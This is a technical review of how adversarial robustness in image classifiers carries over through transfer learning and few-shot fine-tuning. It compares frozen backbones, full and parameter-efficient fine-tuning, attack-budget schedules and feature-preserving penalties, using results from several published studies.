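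The loss of clean accuracy may be avoidable. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) reports that robust ImageNet networks consistently match or beat natural ones on 12 classification tasks. Like the similar result from Utrera and colleagues, this finding concerns transfer performance, not resistance to attacks on the new tasks.

### How much similarity matters

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in image size, subject matter and number of classes, so comparing transfers between them can't isolate the effect of similarity. Shafahi and colleagues ran a more controlled test by splitting CIFAR-100 at random into two halves of 50 classes, each with 25,000 training images. They trained a robust backbone on one half, froze it, and then trained a separate head on clean images from each half.

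On the half of the classes that the backbone was trained on, the classifier reached 64.96% clean and 25.16% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. On the other half, it reached 58.48% and 15.86%. Clean accuracy was therefore about a tenth lower on new classes and robust accuracy more than a third lower, even though the images came from the same collection. The new classes may not explain the whole gap, because the backbone had also trained on the images used to fit the classifier for the first half.

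They average the results from the two halves, get 61.72% clean and 20.51% robust accuracy, and argue that transfer roughly matches adversarial training on all of CIFAR-100, which gave 59.87% and 22.76%. But the averaged figures come from easier tasks, because each half has 50 classes instead of 100.

For the beetles, whether robustness persists depends on how closely the photographs resemble the source data. ImageNet includes several kinds of beetle, so ordinary outdoor pictures would resemble part of it, but microscope images of wing cases would be much less similar.

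### Robust accuracy with five or 25 labels

Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, tested frozen backbones on real few-shot tasks. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on the base classes with PGD-7 at ε = 8/255, averaging the backbone's weights over training. For each five-way task, they froze the backbone and fitted a linear head to the clean support images. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-20 at the same ε, as percentages averaged over 1,000 tasks.

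| Dataset | 1 image per class (5 labels) | 5 images per class (25 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 42.63 / 19.56 | 61.35 / 30.63 |
| CIFAR-FS | 44.76 / 21.01 | 62.23 / 31.60 |
| CUB | 51.93 / 27.24 | 69.83 / 37.06 |
| TieredImageNet | 50.47 / 27.90 | 68.48 / 40.30 |

On the first two datasets, the naturally trained learners that Goldblum and colleagues attacked had 0.00% robust accuracy at the same budget, so the robust backbone helps. But its protection is weak in absolute terms. Always guessing the same class would be right 20% of the time. Under attack on Mini-ImageNet, the robust backbone does no better than that with one label per class and about ten percentage points better with 25 labels.

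CUB consists of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, half of which serve as base classes. The backbone trained on CUB therefore had only about 5,900 training images, compared with 38,400 for Mini-ImageNet, yet its robust accuracy on new classes is higher. A plausible reason is that CUB's base and new classes are similar, since all of them are birds, but the tasks may also differ in difficulty.

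Better clean accuracy doesn't bring a matching gain in robustness. When Subramanya and Pirsiavash replaced ResNet-18 with a much larger network, WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy on one-shot Mini-ImageNet rose by almost ten points, to 52.36%, but robust accuracy rose by less than three, to 22.23%.

Subramanya and Pirsiavash also show that changing only how the head is trained can halve robust accuracy. One method for learning from few labels estimates the distribution of each new class's features, borrowing from similar base classes, then fits the head to many artificial features drawn from that estimate. On five-shot Mini-ImageNet, with a robust backbone trained without weight averaging, this method had nearly the same clean accuracy as the ordinary linear head (58.04% against 59.30%), but robust accuracy fell from 27.96% to 13.97%. They suspect that the head becomes biased towards the artificial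 clean features and leaves margins that are not robust. That fits the two-species example, in which a boundary can separate clean images well and still run too close to many of them.

They trained a CIFAR-FS backbone with interval bound propagation to get a guarantee that doesn't depend on the choice of attack. This method bounds the value each unit in the network could take under any change within the budget. With one labelled image per class, a linear head trained on clean images on top of this backbone had 37.01% clean accuracy and 26.77% accuracy under PGD-20. Its verified accuracy, the share of images on which no attack within the budget can cause an error, was 21.79%. Provable robustness therefore also carries over to new classes, although the verified accuracy here is barely above the 20% that a constant answer would get.

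### Does it help to attack the support images?

An obvious way to improve the margins is to keep the backbone frozen and train the head on attacked support images. Subramanya and Pirsiavash tried this on one-shot Mini-ImageNet, with five labelled images per task.

| Head trained on | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 42.63 ± 0.56% | 19.56 ± 0.45% |
| Images attacked with PGD-7 | 42.00 ± 0.56% | 18.83 ± 0.42% |
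| Images attacked with PGD-20 | 42.03 ± 0.58% | 19.01 ± 0.42% |

They interpret this as a drop in performance, but the 95% intervals overlap. If the three rows used independently sampled tasks, the change in robust accuracy lies between −1.3 and −0.1 points for PGD-7, and between −1.2 and +0.1 points for PGD-20. Robust accuracy may therefore have fallen slightly, and it is very unlikely to have risen by a useful amount.

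The margin argument suggests why. In the two-species example, an attack moves the two labelled photographs one unit towards each other, and the boundary halfway between them stays where it was. The same holds for any number of separable support images if the head maximises its smallest margin and every attack has the same reach *r* in all directions. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, with $\|w\|_2=1$, the head solves

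$$\max_{w,b}\;\min_i\; \left[\,y_i\left(w^\top g(x_i)+b\right)-r\,\right]$$

Subtracting the constant *r* from every margin doesn't change which boundary is best. In a real backbone, the attack's reach varies with the image and the direction, so the boundary can shift a little. But the attacked images are still versions of the same five photographs, and the head needs more photographs to learn that lighting is irrelevant.

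With many labels, training the head on attacked images does improve robustness. Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, transferred a robust ResNet-56 from CIFAR-100 to the full CIFAR-10 and trained only the last layer. They attacked the finished classifier with PGD at about 8/255. A head trained on clean images had 64.9% clean and 12.0% robust accuracy, while a head trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images had 61.3% and 20.3%. Adversarial training of the whole network on CIFAR-10 gave 36.1% robust accuracy.

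The result probably differs from the one-shot result because of how well the head fits its training images. A linear head can easily separate five support images, but it cannot separate 50,000 CIFAR-10 images on these features, so training must trade some errors against others. Attacking thousands of images changes that trade-off by exposing unreliable features. The two experiments also differ in backbone, dataset and number of classes, and neither covers the wide range between five labels and 50,000, so they don't show how many labels a developer needs before attacking the head's training images helps.

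Training a new head cannot make a model robust if its backbone is not. Davchev and colleagues trained a head on attacked images over a naturally trained backbone, again with the full CIFAR-10, and it reached 52.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

### Other tests of persistence

Robustness to ordinary image damage also partly survives on a frozen backbone. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) trained new heads for tasks such as labelling every pixel of a scene, then tested them on images with noise, blur, snow and similar damage. On one dataset, ADE20K, which has 20,210 training images, noise reduced the score of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 49%, but reduced the scores of two versions pre-trained to resist damage by only 18% and 20%. Against weather effects, one of the two was no better than the ordinary network. Yamada and Otani also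 state that adversarially trained networks do not transfer robustness, but for that experiment they fine-tuned the whole network and again tested only ordinary damage. The result therefore does not show whether robustness to adversarial attacks survives on a frozen backbone.

*Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022) transfers robustness from one network to another with a different architecture, using CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet, so it does not test whether robustness survives a change of task.

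In *A Study of the Effects of Transfer Learning on Adversarial Robustness*, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2024) conclude that transfer learning improves robustness by raising standard accuracy, not by carrying robustness directly from source to target. Higher clean accuracy does leave more correct predictions that could survive an attack, but it cannot explain the results of transfers with a frozen backbone. From CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, only the robust backbone gave any robustness, although its clean accuracy was 11 points lower than the natural backbone's.

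Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) make the most ambitious claim of persistence in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*. They want developers to be able to tune a backbone against attacks once and then reuse it for many tasks. Their system, ZePAD, combines two public backbones tuned on adversarial examples with a third trained only on clean images. Each backbone has its own small head, and the more confident heads get more weight in the final answer. After tuning on CIFAR-10, ZePAD had an average robust accuracy of 73.19% on STL10, a collection of everyday photographs with 5,000 labelled training images, compared with 52.03% for an undefended backbone.

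The similarity between the tuning data and the target data mattered here too. On STL10, tuning on CIFAR-10 worked as well as tuning on STL10 itself. On traffic signs, tuning on CIFAR-10 gave 55.00% robust accuracy, compared with 74.93% when tuning on the traffic signs themselves. On the house numbers of SVHN, the figures were 59.47% and 86.97%. Clean accuracy also fell, by 11 points on traffic signs and 17 on SVHN, which accounts for part of the loss in robust accuracy.

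These figures are not comparable with the PGD results above. The attack, AdvEncoder, had a larger budget of 10/255, but it builds its changes from a public backbone without access to the finished classifier, and such attacks can be far weaker. Davchev and colleagues measured 63.0% accuracy for their clean-trained head on a robust backbone when the PGD attack was computed on another network, and 12.0% when it used the classifier's own gradients.

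An experiment by Lei and colleagues on a dataset of animal photographs supports the same conclusion. An undefended backbone had 35.46% robust accuracy and the full system 74.71%, but the same combination of backbones without adversarial tuning reached 59.40%. About 24 of the 39 points gained therefore came from adding backbones that the attacker had not targeted. An attacker who could compute gradients through all three backbones might remove much of that gain. In the tests that Lei and colleagues call white-box, the attacker knows only which public backbones the defender started from.

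## When does updating the whole model help, and when does it destroy robustness?

A frozen backbone keeps its robustness, but a new head can only use the features that the backbone already computes. Shafahi and colleagues found that, even with 50,000 target labels, their frozen transfers reached at most about half the robust accuracy of adversarial training on the target. Updating all the weights can adapt the features to the new classes, but it can also undo the adversarial training that made those features stable. The outcome depends mostly on whether the developer trains on clean or attacked images, and on how many images are available.

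### How clean fine-tuning overwrites robust features

Full fine-tuning on clean images lowers the clean loss, but that loss doesn't reward stability under attack. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a toy model in which each input has one value strongly related to the label and many values weakly related to it. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and the strong value equals it 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak values is 0.05 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak value is almost useless, but averaging all of them reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, so the sign of the average is wrong only about three times in ten million. An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.1 can't flip the strong value, but can shift the average of the weak values from 0.05 to −0.05 and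 reverse nearly every prediction based on it.

A robust classifier relies on the strong value and is right 95% of the time, attacked or not. Clean fine-tuning can raise its clean accuracy to almost 100% by moving weight onto the weak values, but its robust accuracy then drops to almost zero. Fine-tuning on a small target set can still cause this shift, because the strong value would be wrong for about one of the 25 beetle photographs, and the model can fit that photograph only by using the weak values.

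Li and colleagues also derive a formula in which updating more weights lets a model reach 99% accuracy with weaker features. The derivation is flawed because full fine-tuning, as they define it, doubles every weight of a linear classifier. This doesn't change any prediction, so it can't change how strong the features need to be. Their measurements don't depend on this formula.

Shafahi and colleagues measured how much robustness is lost when the whole model is updated. They took a robust CIFAR-100 backbone and used all of CIFAR-10 as the target, with 5,000 clean images per class. They trained the head alone for 10,000 steps and then all the weights for another 10,000. With the backbone frozen, clean accuracy was 72.05% and accuracy under PGD-20 at ε = 8/255 was 17.70%. In the run closest to plain fine-tuning, which gave almost no weight to a penalty on feature changes, clean accuracy rose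 to 89.07% but accuracy under the same attack fell to 0.61%.

Updating the whole model can destroy robustness even when the source and target images are similar. In a transfer from one half of the CIFAR-100 classes to the other, with 500 images per class, fine-tuning with a weak penalty on feature changes left only 1.92% robust accuracy, compared with 15.86% for the frozen backbone.

The damage comes from changing the features, not from overfitting alone. In another experiment, Shafahi and colleagues froze a robust ImageNet backbone and put a deeper head on it, again training on clean CIFAR-100 images. A linear head had fitted 88.84% of the training images, and adding one layer fitted all of them. Clean test accuracy did not improve, but robustness held. PGD-20 is unreliable here because it made even a naturally trained backbone look more robust as the head got deeper. A different attack,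 which uses a loss that does not flatten out when the model is very confident, reduced the natural backbone's accuracy to 0%, while the robust backbone remained robust.

### Does it help to update fewer weights?

Li and colleagues measured robustness during clean fine-tuning, as often as every 50 steps. Their backbone was a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It was pretrained on 14 million clean images, so it started with no robustness from adversarial training, and they attacked it with a budget of only 1/255. One of their target datasets was Caltech-256, which has 256 classes with at least 80 images each. On it, several of the tuning methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 steps, while robust accuracy rose to about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10%.

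The early rise is unsurprising, since a new head starts with random weights and gets almost everything wrong. The later fall fits the toy model, in which training shifts weight onto features that predict well but are easy for an attack to change. A developer could try to stop training at the peak, but finding it requires testing attacks on labelled images held out from training, and someone with 25 labels has few to spare.

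Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes or adds only a small share of the weights. LoRA, one of the most common methods, leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$\hat{y} = W_0x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 weights, while a correction in which *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows has 12,288. Li and colleagues compared LoRA and four other such methods with full fine-tuning and linear probing. For each method, they collected the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy reached at any point in training and computed the area under the resulting curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off.

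| Method | What it trains | Share of weights | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Everything | 100% | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Linear probing | New head | 0.01% | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| LoRA | Thin corrections to attention layers | 1.19% | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| BitFit | Constants added within each layer | 0.13% | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Adapter | Small added modules | 2.03% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
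| Compacter | Compressed added modules | 0.07% | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| (IA)³ | Multipliers on internal values | 0.07% | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

They conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks, while harder tasks call for methods such as Compacter that work on the attention layers, where the network combines information from different patches. The table only weakly supports the claim about harder tasks. On Caltech-256 and CUB, BitFit is within 0.01 of Compacter, and both LoRA and Adapter, which also work in or around the attention layers, do worse than BitFit. The share of weights updated doesn't predict the result either. Still, it seems clear that on every dataset, at least one method that updates very few weights beat full fine-tuning.

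Linear probing performs poorly here, probably because a naturally trained backbone has little robustness to protect. These results therefore can't show which method would best preserve a robust backbone. The target datasets are also fairly large. Even CUB has about 59 images per class, including the test images. Li and colleagues varied the dataset but not the number of images within it.

### Attacking the target images

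Adversarial fine-tuning again trains the model to keep its predictions stable under attack, but with few images it risks robust overfitting. A network with millions of weights can learn to resist attacks on 25 training photographs without becoming any better at resisting attacks on new ones. Schmidt and colleagues found a large gap between robustness on training images and on new images even when using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

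Such a gap doesn't by itself show that test accuracy falls as training goes on, and there is little evidence that it does on small target sets. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, tracked robust accuracy on validation images over 50 epochs (complete passes through the training set) and found negligible overfitting. Two of their datasets had about 33 and 35 training images per class. Theory and ordinary few-shot learning suggest that overfitting could be far worse with five images per class, but these experiments didn't measure that.

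### Where the better choice changes

Shafahi and colleagues ran the most direct test of how the number of labels affects the choice between freezing and adversarial training. They compared three ways to get a robust classifier on subsets of CIFAR-100 with different numbers of images per class. They adversarially trained a model from scratch, adversarially fine-tuned a robust ImageNet model, and froze the robust ImageNet backbone while training only a new head on clean CIFAR-100 images.

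With very few images per class, the frozen backbone was best on every measure, including clean and robust accuracy. As the number of images increased, adversarial fine-tuning became more robust than the frozen backbone. The paper presents these results in a chart, but its text doesn't give the number of images at which a developer should switch.

In their results on the full dataset, with 500 images per class, adversarial training from scratch had nearly twice the robust accuracy of the frozen backbone. Adversarial fine-tuning starts from a robust model, so it should do at least as well. The crossover therefore probably comes before 500 images per class, but it could be anywhere from a handful to several hundred.

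A rough calculation shows why there should be a crossover and what would move it. Suppose that freezing the backbone adds a fixed amount *B* to the robust error, because the features don't quite suit the new classes. Suppose also that learning from *m* labels adds an error of *a*/√*m* when only the head changes, and a larger error of *A*/√*m* when everything changes. The frozen backbone is then better as long as

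$$B+\frac{a}{\sqrt m}<\frac{A}{\sqrt m},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m<\left(\frac{A-a}{B}\right)^2$$

If the features suit the target better and *B* is half as large, adversarial fine-tuning needs four times as many labels to outperform the frozen backbone. ImageNet includes many of the same kinds of object as CIFAR-100, which helps the frozen backbone. *B* would be larger for microscope images of beetle wing cases, so adversarial fine-tuning might outperform the frozen backbone with fewer labels.

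The calculation uses the total number of labels, whereas the experiment counts images per class. Five images for each of CIFAR-100's 100 classes make 500 labels, 20 times as many as in the beetle collection. On a five-class task, freezing the backbone might therefore remain the better choice up to a much higher number of images per class. The experiment also may not have tested updating the whole model, because Shafahi and colleagues don't make clear whether adversarial fine-tuning updated every weight. It gives good reason to prefer freezing when there are very few images per class, but a developer with 50 per class would have to try both freezing and adversarial fine-tuning.

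*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) adversarially fine-tuned a robust ImageNet network on CIFAR, and the result was more robust than a network adversarially trained on CIFAR alone. The experiments used 500 to 5,000 training images per class, so they are strong evidence for updating the whole model when labels are plentiful, but little evidence about whether to do so with 25 labels.

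### Updating every weight with 25 labels

MAML updates all its weights, so testing it shows what full updates do when labels really are scarce. Goldblum and colleagues took a version of MAML trained on attacked images from the base classes and compared ordinary with adversarial fine-tuning on five-way Mini-ImageNet tasks with five images per class. They did the same with ADML, an earlier variant of MAML designed for robustness. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD-20 at ε = 8/255, and includes the naturally trained MAML for comparison.

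| Starting network | Fine-tuned on 25 clean images | Fine-tuned on 25 attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural MAML | 60.25 / 0.03 | 32.45 / 1.55 |
| MAML trained on attacked base-class images | 33.45 / 23.07 | 33.03 / 23.29 |
| ADML | 47.75 / 18.49 | 47.27 / 20.23 |

For the second network, attacking the 25 images added 0.22 points of robust accuracy, which could easily be chance even with 150,000 test samples. ADML gained 1.74 points. The starting network makes a much larger difference, about 20 points, whichever kind of fine-tuning follows.

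Updating every weight on clean images did not wipe out robustness here, although it did on CIFAR-10. This is probably because MAML takes only about ten steps on a new task, compared with 10,000 full-network steps in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Pre-training had also prepared the second network for this kind of update by penalising mistakes on attacked images after fine-tuning. A conventional robust backbone lacks this preparation and might lose more robustness, particularly if it is fine-tuned for longer.

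### Backbones that were never robust

Most publicly available backbones were not adversarially trained, so a developer may have to build robustness entirely on the target task. This can work very poorly with 25 labels, as the first row of the table shows.

Ngnawé and colleagues examined the same problem with larger target sets and much stronger backbones. They adversarially fine-tuned six naturally trained networks on five datasets, each with 100 or more classes. They call the resulting loss of clean accuracy suboptimal transfer. Training against a budget of just 1/255 could lower clean accuracy by up to 14% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and at higher budgets some networks barely learned the task.

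They traced the low accuracy to a delay in learning. In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. With a fixed perturbation budget of 4/255 during training, it took about ten epochs to pass 5% on Caltech-256 and about 25 on Stanford Cars. On FGVC-Aircraft, which has 100 similar-looking types of aircraft, it took more than 30 of the 50 epochs. Longer delays went with lower final accuracy, with a correlation above 90%.

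Their explanation is that strong attacks early in training distort the features that the network needs for the new task. A naturally trained network starts without stable features, and changes that would lower its clean loss may raise its loss under attack. On Stanford Cars, the loss under attack hardly fell for the first 20 epochs. A hard task could cause both a long delay and low accuracy, so a correlation between the two wouldn't show that the delay does the harm. The experiment in which they removed the early attacks provides better evidence.

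### A schedule for the budget

Ngnawé and colleagues let the network learn the task on clean images before making it robust. At epoch *t*, the training budget is α(*t*) times the final budget, where

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[2pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

They set $T_1$ to 12 and $T_2$ to 37 in a run of 50 epochs. With a final budget of 8/255, the network trains on clean images for the first 12 epochs. The budget then rises by 0.32/255 per epoch, reaching 3.2/255 at epoch 22 and 8/255 at epoch 37, where it stays. They based these values on their hardest case, Aircraft with a Swin backbone. Ordinary fine-tuning there took 11 epochs to reach 90% of its final accuracy, and the average delay with a fixed budget lasted until about epoch 37.

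The next table compares the two ways of training for ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, at a budget of 4/255. It lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step length.

| Target | Natural backbone, fixed budget | Natural backbone, schedule | Robust backbone, fixed budget | Robust backbone, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (about 33 images per class) | 7.60 / 4.50 | 78.40 / 38.00 | 78.30 / 62.00 | 80.20 / 49.70 |
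| Cars (about 35 images per class) | 69.60 / 43.20 | 88.90 / 57.70 | 86.10 / 68.40 | 88.40 / 63.90 |
| Caltech-256 | 83.27 / 61.54 | 89.41 / 61.45 | 85.20 / 67.11 | 87.92 / 66.89 |

On hard tasks, the schedule makes natural backbones usable when they would otherwise fail. On Caltech-256, an easier task, it improves only their clean accuracy. The robust backbone still gives the best robust accuracy on all three datasets, with a 24-point lead on Aircraft, even though the natural one was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. The schedule lowers robust accuracy when applied to a robust backbone, possibly because its clean phase overwrites features that were already stable. A developer who can get a robust backbone should therefore use it and train against full-strength attacks from the start.

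Across all six natural backbones, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy than the schedule in 9 of 30 combinations at 4/255. At 8/255, the schedule gave higher robust accuracy in nearly all combinations. The schedule also gave higher expected robustness in every combination. Ngnawé and colleagues use this term for the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target. Because the average includes clean accuracy, it can rise while robust accuracy at the full budget falls. For a ResNet-50 on Caltech-256 at 8/255, the schedule raised expected robustness from 39.93% to 44.03% but lowered robust accuracy from 26.78% to 23.01%.

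A weak attack is unlikely to explain the gains. On Cars with a Swin backbone, robust accuracy at 4/255 was 43.20% under APGD and 42.00% under AutoAttack, a slower combination of four attacks.

The gradual rise in attack strength in the middle of training is essential. When Ngnawé and colleagues trained Swin on clean images of cars for 12 epochs and then switched straight to attacks of size 4/255, clean accuracy fell to 1.90% and never recovered. Raising the strength gradually between epochs 12 and 30 gave 83.00% clean accuracy and 47.30% robust accuracy, which was higher robust accuracy than their standard schedule gave. Starting the rise at epoch 25 and ending it at epoch 50 gave 84.30% clean accuracy but only 24.80% robust accuracy, presumably because the network spent too little time under strong attacks.

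Someone with 25 photographs could not copy these epoch numbers. Twelve epochs of Aircraft training show the network about 40,000 images, and reaching that number with the 25 beetle photographs would take 1,600 epochs. The schedule would have to be set in updates instead, and the network might overfit in the clean phase, long before the attacks began. Ngnawé and colleagues did not vary the number of images per class. They succeeded with more than 3,000 aircraft labels and natural MAML failed with 25, but the backbones and training lengths also differed, so the number of labels may be only part of the reason.

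### Choosing a backbone, a loss and a starting head

A new head can damage even a robust backbone. A randomly initialised head passes nearly arbitrary gradients back through the network at the start of fine-tuning. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2024) therefore train the head first, on attacked images with the backbone frozen, and then fine-tune the whole model adversarially. This method needs a robust backbone, because on a naturally trained one the first stage fails, as it did for Davchev and colleagues, and the second stage starts with a useless head.

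AutoLoRa, which Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli proposed in 2023, instead learns from clean images through a LoRA branch and from attacked images through the robust backbone itself, so the two kinds of update interfere less. It too did worst with a natural backbone. Parameter-efficient tuning can thus limit the conflict between clean and robust training, but these results don't show that it creates robustness in a backbone that lacked it. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether their schedule would work with LoRA.

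*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of such choices. It combined 40 backbones with two losses and three training procedures on six datasets, always training against attacks of 4/255. Its scores average accuracy on clean images, under three types of adversarial attack and on ordinary damage such as blur, so they don't measure adversarial robustness alone. The best combination averaged 66% after 50 epochs of full adversarial fine-tuning. The best results were about 41% with only five epochs and 43% when only the head was trained.

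Robust backbones took the first three places in both of the restricted procedures. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them came ninth, and first place went to a ConvNeXt that had seen only clean images in pre-training. This seems to conflict with the failures that Ngnawé and colleagues found at the same fixed budget. The loss may explain much of the difference. The winning combination used TRADES, which adds two terms:

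$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\right)$$

The first term of the loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image *x*. The second measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when an attack turns *x* into *x*′. Because of the first term, a natural backbone can start learning the task from clean images at the first step, as it does in the early epochs of the schedule. Heuillet and colleagues also tuned separate learning rates for the backbone and the head, which may have helped.

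One study reports that robust backbones do better when fine-tuning uses a different loss from pre-training. But all five of its robust backbones were pre-trained with the classic adversarial loss, so switching always meant switching to TRADES, which was the better loss overall. The experiment therefore can't show whether changing the loss itself helps.

The compute required is a weaker argument against adversarial fine-tuning than it used to be. Zhao found that fine-tuning against single-step attacks, which take one gradient step instead of many, remains stable at perturbation sizes of 4/255 and 8/255, although training a network from scratch this way can fail.

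The shortage of labels is harder to overcome. Heuillet and colleagues describe their datasets as a low-data regime, with training sets ranging from 10 images per class for flowers to about 85 for cats and dogs. They did not vary the number of images per class within a dataset. The flower set comes closest to few-shot learning, but its 102 classes give it 1,020 training labels, and the search for good learning rates used about 255 more. Setting aside the same share of the beetle photographs would leave four of each species for training and one for choosing every setting.

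## Which penalties keep features robust during fine-tuning?

Freezing a robust backbone and fine-tuning it freely on clean images are two extremes. With all of CIFAR-10 as the target, free fine-tuning gained 17 points of clean accuracy over freezing but left almost no robustness. A penalty, or regulariser, is an extra term in the training loss that increases when the model changes in certain ways. Training then makes those changes only where they improve classification enough to outweigh the increase, which may allow a compromise between the two extremes.

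### Keeping features close to the originals

Shafahi and colleagues adapted a method called learning without forgetting, originally meant to stop a network from losing an old skill while it learns a new one. Their version uses feature distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the features of another. It minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(w,z(x_i,\theta),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\big\|z(x_i,\theta)-z(x_i,\theta_r^*)\big\|_2\Big]$$

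Here $z(x_i,\theta)$ is the current features of target image $x_i$, and $z(x_i,\theta_r^*)$ is the features that the original robust backbone computes for the same image. *L* is the ordinary loss of the head *w*. Setting λ = 0 gives plain fine-tuning, and a very large λ approaches a frozen backbone.

Training begins with a warm start that updates only the head for the first half of the steps, then updates all the weights except those in the normalisation layers. To save time, Shafahi and colleagues computed the original features once and stored them, which meant training without the usual random crops and flips. A cropped image's features lay about 5.5 units on average from those of the uncropped image, so the stored features could not be used for cropped images.

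The table shows transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, with 5,000 target images per class and PGD-20 at ε = 8/255. The surviving share is again robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Penalty strength λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 89.07% | 0.61% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% | 5% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% | 19% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% | 22% |
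| 0.01 | 77.73% | 17.55% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% | 25% |
| Frozen backbone | 72.05% | 17.70% | 25% |

At λ = 0.005, the penalty gives seven more points of clean accuracy than freezing the backbone, with almost no loss of robust accuracy. At λ = 0.1, robust accuracy is 0.92 points higher than with the frozen backbone, but Shafahi and colleagues caution that part of this gain comes from a better classifier overall. If the share of correct predictions that survive attack had stayed the same, the higher clean accuracy alone would have added about 0.3 points. The remaining 0.6 points could be due to chance on a test set of 10,000 images.

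It isn't obvious why this works at all, because the penalty only looks at clean images. Write $z$ for the current features and $z_0$ for the original ones. For any attack δ,

$$\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|\le\|z(x+\delta)-z_0(x+\delta)\|+\|z_0(x+\delta)-z_0(x)\|+\|z_0(x)-z(x)\|$$

The left side is how far an attack moves the new features. On the right, the middle term is how far the attack moves the original features, which robust pre-training keeps small. The last term is the drift on the clean image, which the penalty limits. The loss does not directly limit the remaining term, the drift on the attacked image. The method therefore relies on the features drifting about as little at *x* + δ as at *x*. The table suggests that this holds when training uses 50,000 images.

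### Limiting how later layers amplify an attack

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *CARTL*, constrain the network in two places. They freeze the early layers of a robust network and fine-tune the last few blocks on clean target images. During pre-training on the source, they add a penalty to the adversarial training loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{AT}}+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt d}\sum_i\big\|f(x_i)-f(\tilde x_i)\big\|_2$$

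Here *f* is the output of the layers that are later frozen, *d* is the number of values in that output, and $\tilde x_i$ is the attacked version of source image $x_i$. The penalty makes these layers produce similar features for clean and attacked images.

The other constraint, non-expansive fine-tuning, applies to the layers that learn from target data. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. These factors multiply from layer to layer, so four layers that each double a distance can turn a small difference between clean and attacked features into one 16 times as large. For a layer with weight matrix *W*, the factor is the largest singular value σ(*W*). Chen and colleagues therefore replace the matrix with

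$$W_*=\beta\,\frac{W}{\sigma(W)},\qquad 0<\beta\le1$$

which caps the factor at β. This is a hard limit on the weights instead of an extra term in the loss, and it holds for every input, not only the target images.

Limiting the factor probably helps because it stops training from separating classes by magnifying tiny differences in the features. A small factor alone doesn't make a classifier robust, since halving all the scores also halves the gaps between them.

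Chen and colleagues tested the method on a transfer from CIFAR-100 to all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-100 at ε = 8/255, both in per cent.

| Training | Last 4 blocks fine-tuned | Last 6 blocks | Last 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust source, plain fine-tuning | 83.22 / 25.23 | 86.92 / 25.38 | 90.82 / 18.54 |
| Robust source, non-expansive fine-tuning | 83.72 / 26.29 | 86.87 / 27.95 | 90.92 / 29.97 |
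| Source penalty and non-expansive fine-tuning | 85.51 / 28.47 | 87.79 / 30.94 | 91.30 / 29.34 |

Non-expansive fine-tuning adds one point of robust accuracy with four blocks and 11 points with eight, where there are more layers to amplify an attack. The source penalty adds two or three points with four or six blocks but nothing with eight. It is also less practical because the developer must decide which layers to freeze before pre-training begins. Someone who downloads a pre-trained backbone for the beetles could use only non-expansive fine-tuning, which limits the weights.

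Robust accuracy depends heavily on β. With the source penalty and eight blocks, β = 1 gave 17.62% robust accuracy, no better than plain fine-tuning, while β = 0.4 gave 29.34%. Clean accuracy differed by less than half a point, so a developer who measured only clean accuracy would not notice the difference in robustness.

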